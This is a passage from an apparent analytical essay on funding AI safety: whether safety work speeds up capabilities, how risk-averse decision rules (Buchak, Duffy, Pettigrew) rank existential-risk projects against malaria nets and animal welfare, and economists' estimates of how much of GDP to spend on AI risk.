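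Another defence is that early progress prevents an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that developers could later use all at once. On this view, pushing capabilities forward brings dangerous AI sooner but slows progress once AI is nearly dangerous, which is when safety research and regulation may be most useful. A model would therefore need to include both the date when dangerous AI arrives and the number of months spent just short of it. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects both this argument and the claim that others would do the work anyway, arguing that their downsides are much larger than they appear. Ngo objected that people had used the overhang argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, which left almost nothing to slow progress down later.

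### How much acceleration cancels out a career

The AI submodel in Denkenberger and colleagues' papers gives a rough idea of how much sooner dangerous AI would have to arrive to cancel out a safety researcher's work. It assumes that the field will have about 500 researchers when dangerous AI arrives, and that each newcomer eventually adds 2.3 people to it. If the field is growing by 20% a year at that point, it gains one researcher about every four days. So if a newcomer makes dangerous AI arrive more than about nine days sooner, the field will have fewer researchers when the AI arrives than it would have had without the newcomer.

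One commenter on Ngo's post thought the AI safety community had brought AI forward by 24 to 48 months at most, since other organisations were already scaling up. That is 1.5 to 3 days per researcher if there were 500 researchers, well under the limit. With only 100 researchers, it is 7 to 15 days each, which could make the average researcher's effect negative. But if Ngo is right, a few projects caused most of the acceleration, so the average is a poor estimate for someone who works on something else.

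This calculation counts only the researchers at the end. It leaves out how useful their work is and whether more powerful models make it easier. Ngo and Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, disagree mainly about these two points. Marks agreed that much alignment research had made AI more valuable commercially. He thought this was almost inevitable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. But he wanted a fuller account of the benefits. Today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and people can read much of their reasoning as ordinary text. Marks thought safety work had probably helped with both.

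Ngo answered that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. He was not even confident that accelerating AI had been bad for the world. His main complaint was that people who wanted to do exciting and prestigious work had found altruistic reasons for it. Another commenter replied that anyone who wants to reject the whole approach has to say how large the harm was. A cost-effectiveness model needs that number too. Researchers' bad reasoning may be a reason to distrust their estimates of *f*, but it doesn't show whether the true value is negative.

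### Commercial incentives and crowding out

If companies will anyway fix the faults that annoy customers, a donor who pays for the same work achieves little and may bring stronger models to market sooner. One commenter on Ngo's post concluded that commercially useful safety work is probably "worse than useless" unless there is a specific argument for it, and preferred work on problems that companies have no reason to solve. Another objected that governments may not be willing to pause AI until a problem is solved, even if it is obvious enough for companies to work on. Earlier work can therefore still help. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) took a middle position in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, advising governments and others who act in the public interest to support the kinds of alignment work that reduce accidents or misuse.

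Commercially useful work may also displace research with a longer horizon. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason and behave, fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and controlling models rose from 18% to 60%. These shares are consistent with displacement but don't prove it, because the field may have grown while a small group of theorists kept publishing at the same rate. The 2020 percentages would fit a total of 34 papers, 6 of them on agent foundations, and 6 papers would be 0.6% of 1,000.

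Jan Kulveit, who works with a Prague research group, described how funding can push people towards capabilities research. In early 2023 his group discussed ways to get more out of language models, such as letting them write down their thoughts. It published none of them, to avoid speeding up AI, and worked on theory instead. Kulveit said the group then struggled to keep staff and raise money, and got almost no credit for holding back, though its funding improved in 2026.

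Most models can't represent crowding out properly. Dickens's 2016 spreadsheet allowed a newcomer to add as little as half a researcher to the field, but never a negative amount, and the Center for AI Safety's relevance weights can't be negative either. Research that displaces something better therefore counts as a gain.

### When policy raises risk

The evidence on policy consists mostly of arguments and theoretical models. Carl Shulman has argued that a pause in AI development would achieve more later on, and that an early one, especially if it is voluntary, could use up the opportunity. In Gan's model, a slowdown can do harm in a different way. If safety research teaches people nothing, giving it a constant extra share of computing power at the expense of capability research can raise the total risk, because the world spends longer with each generation of dangerous models. An early pause,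 by contrast, can lower the risk even if people learn nothing, because computing power builds up in the meantime and developers then pass through the dangerous stages faster. A slowdown also gives people time to learn, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger.

Political backlash is even harder to model. Claire Zabel warns that an election can ruin the prospects of a group tied to one party. This suggests that the chance of harm depends on who is in power, so a fixed 30% could be far too high one year and too low the next.

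### A probability or a theory

In 2026 a student published a calculator for the value of a career in AI safety, and a commenter said its biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does harm. The student suggested assuming a 90% chance that each doubling of the field reduces AI risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it increases the risk by 10%. The average is an 8% reduction per doubling, so the correction lowers the result by only a fifth.

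The commenter was not sure this was the right approach. They thought that people should be able to explain, before starting a career in AI safety, why past safety work did harm and how they will avoid doing the same. They considered this more important than any change to the calculator's inputs.

A single probability of harm for the whole field lowers the value of every AI safety project by the same proportion. It can change the comparison with malaria nets, but it can't help a donor choose between two safety projects. A theory of what causes the harm can help with that choice. If most of the harm comes from making AI products more useful, a modeler should give a project to improve chatbots a much higher chance of backfiring than one on agent foundations.

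The student's version also assumes that the whole field either reduces risk or increases it, whereas the CCM draws each project's outcome separately. If backfires are independent, a donor can reduce the chance of an overall loss by funding many projects. But spreading money among similar projects gives little protection if their backfires share a cause, such as commercial acceleration.

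## Decision rules that give less weight to improbable benefits

A donor can accept every number in a cost-effectiveness model and still refuse to rank options by expected value. In the earlier simulation example, spending on AI safety saved more lives on average than spending on malaria nets, but it would almost certainly save nobody. A donor who wants to be fairly sure of helping might choose the nets.

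In 2023 Laura Duffy examined preferences like this in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* One of her examples is a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 lives and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The expected values are 9.9 and 12 lives, so a donor who maximises expected value chooses the 1% chance. That donor must also prefer a 1 in 100 billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion lives to the 99% chance of saving 10, because its expected value is also 12.

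### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed the best-known alternative, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), and applied it to donations in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023). Rank the possible outcomes of an option from the worst, *u*<sub>1</sub>, to the best, *u*<sub>n</sub>, and let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the probability of getting at least *u*<sub>i</sub>. Then

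REU = *u*<sub>1</sub> + *r*(*p*<sub>2</sub>) × (*u*<sub>2</sub> − *u*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *r*(*p*<sub>n</sub>) × (*u*<sub>n</sub> − *u*<sub>n−1</sub>)

The risk function *r* turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is the ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup>, uncertain improvements get less weight than their probability, and the reduction is proportionally larger for less likely improvements.

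Buchak's example is a trip to the beach, worth 2 in cold weather (a 20% chance), 3 in warm weather (40%) and 6 in hot weather (40%). The visitor is certain of at least 2, has an 80% chance of at least 1 more, and has a 40% chance of a further 3. The expected value is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4. The function *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup> squares these probabilities, which lowers the trip's value to 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

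To measure a donor's risk aversion, Duffy asks how high the probability of saving 1,000 lives must be before the donor prefers it to saving 10 lives for certain. A donor who maximises expected value switches at 1%. Suppose that another donor switches at 5%. The gamble is worth *r*(0.05) × 1,000, which must equal 10, so *r*(0.05) = 0.01. If *r* is a power function, *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, then

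*k* = ln 0.01 / ln 0.05 ≈ 1.54

For a one-in-a-million chance, this donor needs a payoff about 1,700 times as large as an expected value maximiser would. An expected value maximiser would accept a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 million lives instead of saving 10 for certain. This donor would require a chance of saving about 17 billion, twice the number of people now alive.

The chance of doing harm matters even more. Suppose that a project has a small probability *g* of preventing a catastrophe and a probability *h* of causing an equally large one. Compared with doing nothing, its risk-weighted value is proportional to

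*r*(*g*) − [1 − *r*(1 − *h*)] ≈ *g*<sup>*k*</sup> − *k* × *h*

The rule greatly reduces the benefit's weight and slightly increases the harm's. The last column of the table shows how much likelier the benefit must be than the harm for the project to be worth funding, if *g* is one in a million.

| Donor switches at | Exponent *k* | Payoff needed for a one-in-a-million chance, relative to an expected value maximiser | Required ratio of *g* to *h* |
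|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2% | 1.18 | 12 | 14 |
| 3% | 1.31 | 76 | 100 |
| 5% | 1.54 | 1,700 | 2,600 |
| 10% | 2 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

Few people would claim that an AI safety project is 2,600 times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one. Yet a donor with an exponent of 1.54 is not unusually cautious about ordinary gambles. This donor gives the worse of two equally likely outcomes about twice as much weight as the better one. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) reports Buchak's suggestion that a ratio of five is close to the limit of what is reasonable.

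### The world, one's own effect, and unknown probabilities

The formula can apply either to the whole world or to the difference the donor makes. Aversion to bad states of the world gives extra weight to futures that go badly, whoever is responsible. Difference-making risk aversion is a reluctance to spend money that will probably change nothing or do harm. Ambiguity aversion is a reluctance to rely on probabilities that are themselves uncertain.

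Buchak compares three programmes that all raise expected value by the same amount. In the version below, the world has a 10% chance of a terrible outcome (−100), an 80% chance of a neutral one (0) and a 10% chance of a wonderful one (+100). "Insurance" makes the terrible outcome one percentage point less likely. A "lottery ticket" makes the wonderful outcome one percentage point more likely. A "steady programme" adds 1.25 if the outcome is neutral.

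| | Gain in expected value | Averse to bad states of the world | Averse to making no difference | Averse to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 1 | 1.81 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Steady programme | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Lottery ticket | 1 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The second and third columns both use *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup>. For a donor who looks at the whole world, insurance raises the chance of avoiding the terrible outcome from 90% to 91%. The weight on avoiding it rises from 0.81 to 0.8281, which is worth 0.0181 × 100 = 1.81. A donor who looks only at their own effect sees a 1% chance of making a difference of 100, which is worth 0.01<sup>2</sup> × 100 = 0.01. With the same degree of risk aversion, preventing a catastrophe is therefore the best option for the first donor and nearly worthless for the second.

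In the last column, the donor thinks insurance and the lottery ticket could each change the probability by zero to two percentage points. Buchak's rule for such cases, α-maximin, takes a weighted average of the highest and lowest expected values. Here the lowest gets three-quarters of the weight, so both programmes are worth 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

Buchak points out that risk aversion about the world never makes the steady programme the best of the three, because insurance is always better. AI safety is partly insurance, since it makes extinction less likely. But most of its value in long-term models comes from vast futures that may themselves be improbable, and a donor who gives those futures less weight because they are improbable is treating AI safety more like a lottery ticket.

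### Duffy's rankings

Duffy compared malaria nets, campaigns for road safety laws, cage-free campaigns for hens, two ways of improving the lives of farmed shrimp, and four hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk. Of these four, the "risky" projects would do more good than the "conservative" ones if they worked, but are less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. She modelled both kinds with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

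In the table below, a score of 3 means a benefit of 1,000 units per $1,000, and −3 means a harm of 1,000 units. The units can differ between columns, so scores are comparable only within a column. The difference-making column uses a donor who switches at 5%.

| | Expected value | Difference-making | Lower ambiguity aversion | Higher ambiguity aversion | Bad states of the world | Bad states plus higher ambiguity aversion |
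|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky project, long effect | 5.0 | −5.3 | 3.7 | −5.1 | 4.3 | −4.2 |
| Conservative project, long effect | 4.6 | −3.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Risky project, shorter effect | 3.2 | −3.3 | 1.7 | −3.1 | 2.3 | −2.2 |
| Conservative project, shorter effect | 2.8 | −1.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Less ammonia in shrimp ponds | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
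| Stunning shrimp before slaughter | 1.6 | 0.85 | 1.3 | 0.77 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Malaria nets | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

With difference-making risk aversion, the hen project ranks first, the bed net project ranks third, and all four existential risk projects are worse than doing nothing. Rethink Priorities found that a donor who switches at 3% would already reject all four. Duffy also tried weighted linear utility, which gives bad outcomes extra weight in proportion to how bad they are, and got nearly the same results.

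The columns for ambiguity aversion use a more lenient standard. A project gets credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not it actually prevents one, but pessimistic estimates of the reduction get more weight. By this standard, the conservative projects keep at least roughly half their value, while the risky ones are rated as harmful at the higher level of aversion. A donor who dislikes ambiguity therefore has reason to avoid projects that could easily backfire, but not AI safety in general.

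Hen campaigns beat nets by more than a factor of ten under nearly every rule and level of aversion. The exception is weighted linear utility at its highest level of aversion, which rates the campaigns slightly worse than doing nothing because of a small chance that they do great harm. The campaigns' large advantage depends on Duffy's assumptions that hens are about 90% likely to be sentient and, if so, have on average 29% of a human's capacity for welfare. If their capacity is 1% to 4% of a human's, the campaigns are still probably better than nets, but by less than a factor of ten.

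The road safety campaign shows that risk aversion also matters within global health. It had about a 24% chance of success and the same expected value as nets. With an exponent of 1.54, a 24% chance gets a weight of 11%, which should cut the campaign's value by slightly more than half. In Duffy's results, the campaign falls to about half the value of nets, which is consistent with a power function.

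Duffy's other study, Rethink Priorities (2023), counts only the next few generations. It includes two $100 million projects with almost the same expected value, 188 and 200 DALYs averted per $1,000, about ten times that of nets. Each has a 90% chance of changing existential risk. If they do change it, the first has a 10% chance of raising it and the second a 45% chance, but the second does more good if it lowers the risk. For a difference-making donor who switches at 3%, the first project is worth about 2 units, a tenth as much as nets, and the second about -60. With the higher level of ambiguity aversion, the projects are worth about 130 and 40 units, and nets about 16.

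Rethink Priorities wrote that aversion to bad states of the world makes reducing existential risk more cost-effective relative to other causes, as Buchak's insurance example would suggest. But in Duffy's tables, this rule reduces the existential risk projects' advantage over nets. The conservative project with a long effect is about 2,000 times as good as nets under expected value and about 400 times as good under this rule. Since risk aversion should increase the weight on preventing catastrophes, the two calculations probably value a catastrophe differently.

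In early November 2023, Duffy corrected the estimate of the world's malaria burden and ran the models again. The original estimate of 63 million DALYs a year also included neglected tropical diseases, and a reader cited about 46 million for malaria alone. The correction affected only the rule about bad states of the world and made no appreciable difference to the results. Duffy also replaced rounded scores in the tables with more precise ones, and some changed by more than rounding can explain. Under weighted linear utility, the conservative project with a long effect went from −2 to −3.8, and the one with a shorter effect went from 0 to −1.6. Both changes strengthen the case against existential risk work for donors who use that rule.

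### The desire to make a difference

Difference-making risk aversion gives the strongest case against AI safety, so it matters whether a donor who wants to do good should have it. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that it conflicts with benevolence, which they define as wanting the world to be better. They illustrate this with a coin flip that affects how well the world goes. These payoffs are a version of their example:

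| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 25 |

Suppose the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 either way, while option B adds nothing on heads and 25 on tails. With an exponent of 1.54, a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.345, so the donor values B's improvement at only 8.6 and chooses A. But A gives the world an even chance of being worth 10 or 20, and B gives it an even chance of being worth 10 or 25. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should prefer B, however much they dislike risk.

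In another example, two donors, Rio and Renzo, can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one succeeds if both donors choose them. With the same exponent, each donor values the risky project at 1.38 lives and picks the safe one unless its harm is worth more than 0.62 lives. If both pick the safe project, together they may achieve as little as 2.76 lives' worth of good, whereas both picking the risky one would save four lives for certain.

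Greaves and colleagues show that aversion to ambiguity about one's own effect can cause the same kind of failure. Suppose one donor's bet saves lives if a ball drawn from an urn is black, and another donor's bet saves lives if it is red. If both bet on the same draw, one of them must win, even if nobody knows the mix of colours. But to avoid the ambiguity, each donor may instead choose an urn with a known mix and a smaller prize.

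One could reply that people also want their own lives to be meaningful, and that a donation that changes nothing may seem like a wasted sacrifice. Greaves and colleagues accept that this may explain the preference, and they do not call it immoral. But they doubt that the preference makes sense for someone whose life is supposed to get its meaning from benevolence.

St Jules (*Better difference-making views*, 2024) has some sympathy for difference-making but raises further objections. The standard version compares every option with a default, usually doing nothing, which gives inaction a special status that consequentialists reject. It could also discourage almost any action. Suppose acting and not acting are equally likely to cause a tornado through some chain of accidents, but in different circumstances. The standard version gives more weight to the tornado the donor might cause than to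 the one the donor might prevent.

One remedy St Jules considers is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. In the coin example, this compares 10 with 10 and 20 with 25, so B wins. But it makes the result depend on people the donor doesn't affect, and it gives up much of the appeal of judging options by the difference one makes. Another remedy gives less than proportional weight to very large harms as well as very large benefits. That would avoid paralysis but still tend to favour nets over a tiny chance of preventing extinction.

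### Many donors acting together

Buchak asks whether giving is an individual or a collective enterprise, which matters because a group can be nearly certain of some success even when each member will probably fail. Suppose 1,000 donors each fund an independent project with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives. With an exponent of 1.54, a donor acting alone values the project at only 0.84 lives. The group can expect about ten successes, give or take three, and by the same rule values its combined effect at nearly nine lives per donor, which removes most of the penalty for risk.

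Acting together helps AI safety less, because all the donors are trying to prevent the same catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 donors together lower its probability by one percentage point, each contributing an equal share. Their donations are worth about 40 times as much when valued as a group effort as when each donor considers only their own share. But the group still has a 99% chance of changing nothing, so the risk-weighted value is only about a twelfth of the expected value.

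According to Greaves and colleagues, a group that cares about its combined effect avoids the failure in Rio and Renzo's case. But they see no clear reason to stop at any particular group. If the group includes everyone, its members are close to caring about the state of the world again.

### Could risk aversion favour extinction?

Even a donor who cares only about the state of the world may not want to prevent extinction, since a surviving humanity could be miserable. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew used Buchak's theory to argue that risk aversion could favour hastening extinction. His model has four possible futures:

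| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | About 99% | 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10<sup>4</sup> |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10<sup>19</sup> |

Lowering the probability of extinction raises the probabilities of the other three futures proportionally. Expected value clearly favors this, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. But with an exponent of 1.5, the happy future's weight falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the miserable future's weight rises to about 1 in 7 million. Under this weighting, preventing extinction does more harm than good, and a charity working for a peaceful end to humanity ranks above doing nothing.

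In this model, the ranking reverses at an exponent of about 1.4. One of Duffy's donors who switches at 3% would therefore want to prevent extinction, and one who switches at 5% would want to cause it. The result also depends on the probability of the miserable future, which is a guess. If that probability were one in a billion, no realistic exponent would favour extinction, because losing the mediocre futures would outweigh avoiding the misery.

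Pettigrew extended the argument to donors who are not risk-averse. He compared them to the leader of eight roped climbers who must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. Many of the people extinction would affect are probably risk-averse, so even a donor who is comfortable with risk might have to favour extinction on their behalf.

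Pettigrew did not consider this a definitive case for ending humanity. Mogensen reads it as a reason to doubt that philosophers should set priorities by combining a theory of value with a decision rule and accepting whatever follows. One commenter argued instead that a rule with such an absurd implication can't be a good account of ordinary caution. Pettigrew replied that maximizing expected value has implausible implications too, such as letting a million people die to raise the probability of a billion-year future by 1 in 10<sup>14</sup>.

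Mogensen objects to the step from one donor's risk aversion to everyone else's. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other nothing. With *r*(*p*) = *p*<sup>2</sup>, each values the flip at 2.75 and would refuse it. Pettigrew's method adds up welfare within each outcome before adjusting for risk. The total is certain to rise from 10 to 11, so his method favors the flip even though both people would refuse it. Respect for people's attitudes to risk can't justify a method with this result.

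The alternative is to calculate each person's risk-weighted welfare first and then add up the results. This respects both people's wishes, but it means choosing a total of 10 over a guaranteed 11. The utilitarians in Pettigrew's argument can't accept that, because they judge actions only by how good their outcomes are.

The alternative also fails when an action affects who will exist. A person who might never be born has no welfare in some outcomes, and so has no risk-weighted figure to add. Mogensen tests a fix that first calculates a value for each possible population. In one example, adding a person with a life worth living to one outcome lowers the gamble's value from 6.67 to 4.55, although nobody else is worse off.

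These objections undermine the claim that every donor should favour extinction out of respect for future people, but not Pettigrew's argument about donors who apply their own aversion to risk. Those donors can still reject his conclusion by disputing the probability of the miserable future or giving up the rule.

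## How economists estimate worthwhile spending on AI risk

A donor with a limited sum wants to know which cause should get the next dollar, while economists have asked how much a whole country should spend on AI risk. In theory, it should keep spending until one more dollar of safety is worth no more to its citizens than the dollar of consumption they give up. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, tried to calculate this amount for the United States. Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI.

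### The value of a statistical life

Governments already put a price on safety when they write rules on roads or pollution, using the value of a statistical life. This value is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million.

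Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life either by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death or by studying how they behave. American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that workers get for dangerous jobs, according to Shulman and Thornley (2024) in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* The US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

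Jones begins with a simple calculation. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

That is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger will come in the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the payment out by paying 5% to 10% of their income each year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

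The $100,000 is the most a person would pay to remove the whole risk. How much a country should spend also depends on how much risk the money removes.

### Jones's model

In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of *T* years. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. If each person spends *x* on safety, the probability of extinction is

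δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−α*N**x*</sup>

- δ<sub>0</sub> is the risk if nobody spends anything. Jones's baseline is 1%.
- φ is the share of that risk which unlimited spending could remove. The baseline is 50%.
- *N* is the number of people, so *Nx* is total spending.
- α sets how quickly spending removes the removable part.

Few people have any intuition about α, so Jones asks what share of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on safety. He calls this share ξ and sets it at 50%. (If *x* is a fraction of income over the whole period, α*N* = −*T* ln(1 − ξ).) A year's GDP therefore reduces the risk to

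0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 1% × 0.5 = 0.75%

A second year's GDP would bring it down to 0.625%, and no amount of money would bring it below 0.5%.

Jones values the remaining life of an average American at 180 times yearly consumption. This falls to about 120 after two adjustments: the danger comes after ten years, when a 40-year-old has perhaps 30 years left instead of 40, and people discount the future by about 1% a year. Eliminating the half percentage point of risk that spending can remove is therefore worth 0.5% × 120 = 0.6 years of income. Each further dollar spent is a greater sacrifice than the last, because people have less left to live on.

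At these baseline values, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. If *W* is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years of income, this happens roughly when

ξ × *T* × *W* < 1

The left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3 in the baseline. If any one of δ<sub>0</sub>, φ or ξ were a fifth as large, the left side would be 0.6, and the country should spend nothing.

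### Ten million draws

Since nobody knows the true values of the inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input from a uniform distribution, in which every value within the range is equally likely.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Best share of GDP if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (δ<sub>0</sub>) | 1% | 0% to 2% | 8.3% at a risk of 0.5%, 23.2% at 2% |
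| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% | 5.9% at 20%, 20.8% at 80% |
| Share of that part removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% | 7.2% at 20%, 12.5% at 80% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million | 8.3% at $5 million, 20.2% at $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives (*T*) | 10 | 5 to 20 | 16.9% at 5 years, 10.2% at 20 |

Across the Monte Carlo draws, the best level of spending has a mean of 8.1% of GDP a year and a median of 6.4%. It is zero in 33.1% of draws and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, so it rarely falls between the two. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's view that the country should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

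These results count only people now alive. When Jones also counted one future generation as large as the present one, the mean rose to 18.4% and the share of draws at zero fell to 15%.

The range for the initial risk matters most. Extending it from 0–2% to 0–10% raises the mean to 20.7%. In the model, the first dollar's benefit is proportional to the risk, the removable share and the value of life, so a fivefold change in any of them has the same effect. But estimates of AI risk differ by far more than a factor of five, while the range for the value of life spans only a factor of three. Jones chose 0–2% to be conservative. The median answer in the survey of AI researchers he cites was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

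The uniform ranges for effectiveness are generous. They imply a 50% chance that spending can remove more than half of the risk, and only a 10% chance that it can remove less than a tenth. Jones has no data to support either range, and in slides from July 2025 he listed the evidence on effectiveness as an open question. The same slides contain a rougher estimate of 1.8% of GDP. It multiplies the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending (0.1), the size of the risk (0.1%) and the value of life (180 years of consumption). The paper gets the same 1.8% by assuming a fall one-tenth as large and a risk ten times as high.

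### Ten years of spending counted as one

By Jones's figures, the baseline policy costs more than it is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP. This spending removes two-thirds of the removable risk. Removing all of it would be worth 0.6 years of income, so the benefit is 0.4 years. The model seems to measure income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years, so it counts ten years of spending as one year.

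If both are in single years, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Roughly 15% of draws from Jones's ranges would then justify spending anything at all, compared with 67% in the paper. The rough estimate of 1.8% of GDP would fall to 0.18%, which is still about $56 billion a year.

Safety spending could still be a good use of public money, because Jones's baseline uses a very pessimistic assumption about what money can do. In it, spending a year's American GDP, about $31 trillion, removes 25 basis points of risk. That is $1.2 trillion per basis point, compared with $10 billion in the most pessimistic estimate from the earlier comparison with global health. The $10 billion estimate was for a much smaller budget, and the first projects a country funds may be far better than the average project in a programme costing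 trillions. Jones's formula allows for very little of this, since the first dollar in his baseline removes only 1.4 times as much risk as the average dollar in the first year's GDP. By contrast, the logarithmic returns in Denkenberger and colleagues' papers make early money many times more effective than later money.

In August 2025, Jones said that spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, was straightforward to justify. Counting only American lives, at $10 million each and without discounting, the spending is worthwhile if it reduces risk by at least 0.3 basis points. The baseline formula implies a reduction of about 0.1 basis points, while the $10 billion estimate implies 10 basis points. The case for spending $100 billion is therefore strong if early spending works even roughly as well as donors assume in their models.

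### Would people really pay that much?

In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, Chevalier (2025) agreed that society should invest significantly but doubted that $10 million per life describes how people treat extinction. She roughly calculated that about $3 billion of US spending on asteroid defence lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million Americans, that is about 4,000 lives saved on average, or $0.75 million per life. Jones's comparable figure, after allowing for the ten-year wait, is $7.5 million.

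At $0.75 million, the left side of Jones's condition falls from 3 to 0.3, so optimal spending in the baseline would be zero even in his published model. But low spending on asteroids may only reflect governments' neglect of small risks. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that the public may have trouble judging improbable dangers, and expects the problem to be worse for AI, where even experts disagree about the probability.

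Her other objection is that a country that prevents human extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing, whereas someone who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves. Each government therefore has a reason to let others pay. If rich countries slowed their AI development, poorer ones might even speed up theirs.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reached a conclusion closer to Jones's. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), they calculate that a planner acting for all of society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a risk of around 1%. But they compare risky AI with AI that is certain to turn out well, so the 10% is what society would pay for complete safety. Like Jones's $100,000, the figure doesn't show whether anyone could achieve the reduction in risk that society would be paying for.

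### What the money would buy

At a conference in July 2025, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked what investment in reducing AI risk would consist of. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, so a country can't choose its safety budget separately from its pace of development. He also doubts that surveys give reliable probabilities, since answers change with the wording of the question.

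The economist Joshua Gans writes in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that society won't do so because AI is too valuable. If he is right, safety mainly requires giving up the benefits of faster progress, a loss that Jones's spending variable *x* doesn't include.

In an earlier model, Jones studied what people would lose if AI were slowed down. In the model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. People who care a great deal about extra income would accept a 33% risk of extinction. People with a more realistic level of caution would accept 2% or less, because those who are already comfortable gain little from consuming more. But if AI also cured enough diseases to halve death rates, even cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%. Slowing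 AI down could therefore sacrifice little or a great deal, depending on how much AI would improve medicine.

Money can also change how companies compete. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of firms, because above a certain number they race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. A subsidy for AI companies could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how many firms compete.

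Jones's formula can't represent a subsidy that raises the risk, since φ and ξ are never negative. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten), feared that spending $100 billion a year would do more harm than good, but thought much would depend on who made the decisions. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions a different assumption, that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm humans, and examines what incentives it would have to help them. Any such incentive would lower δ<sub>0</sub> and therefore the best amount to spend.

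### An ordinary cost-benefit test

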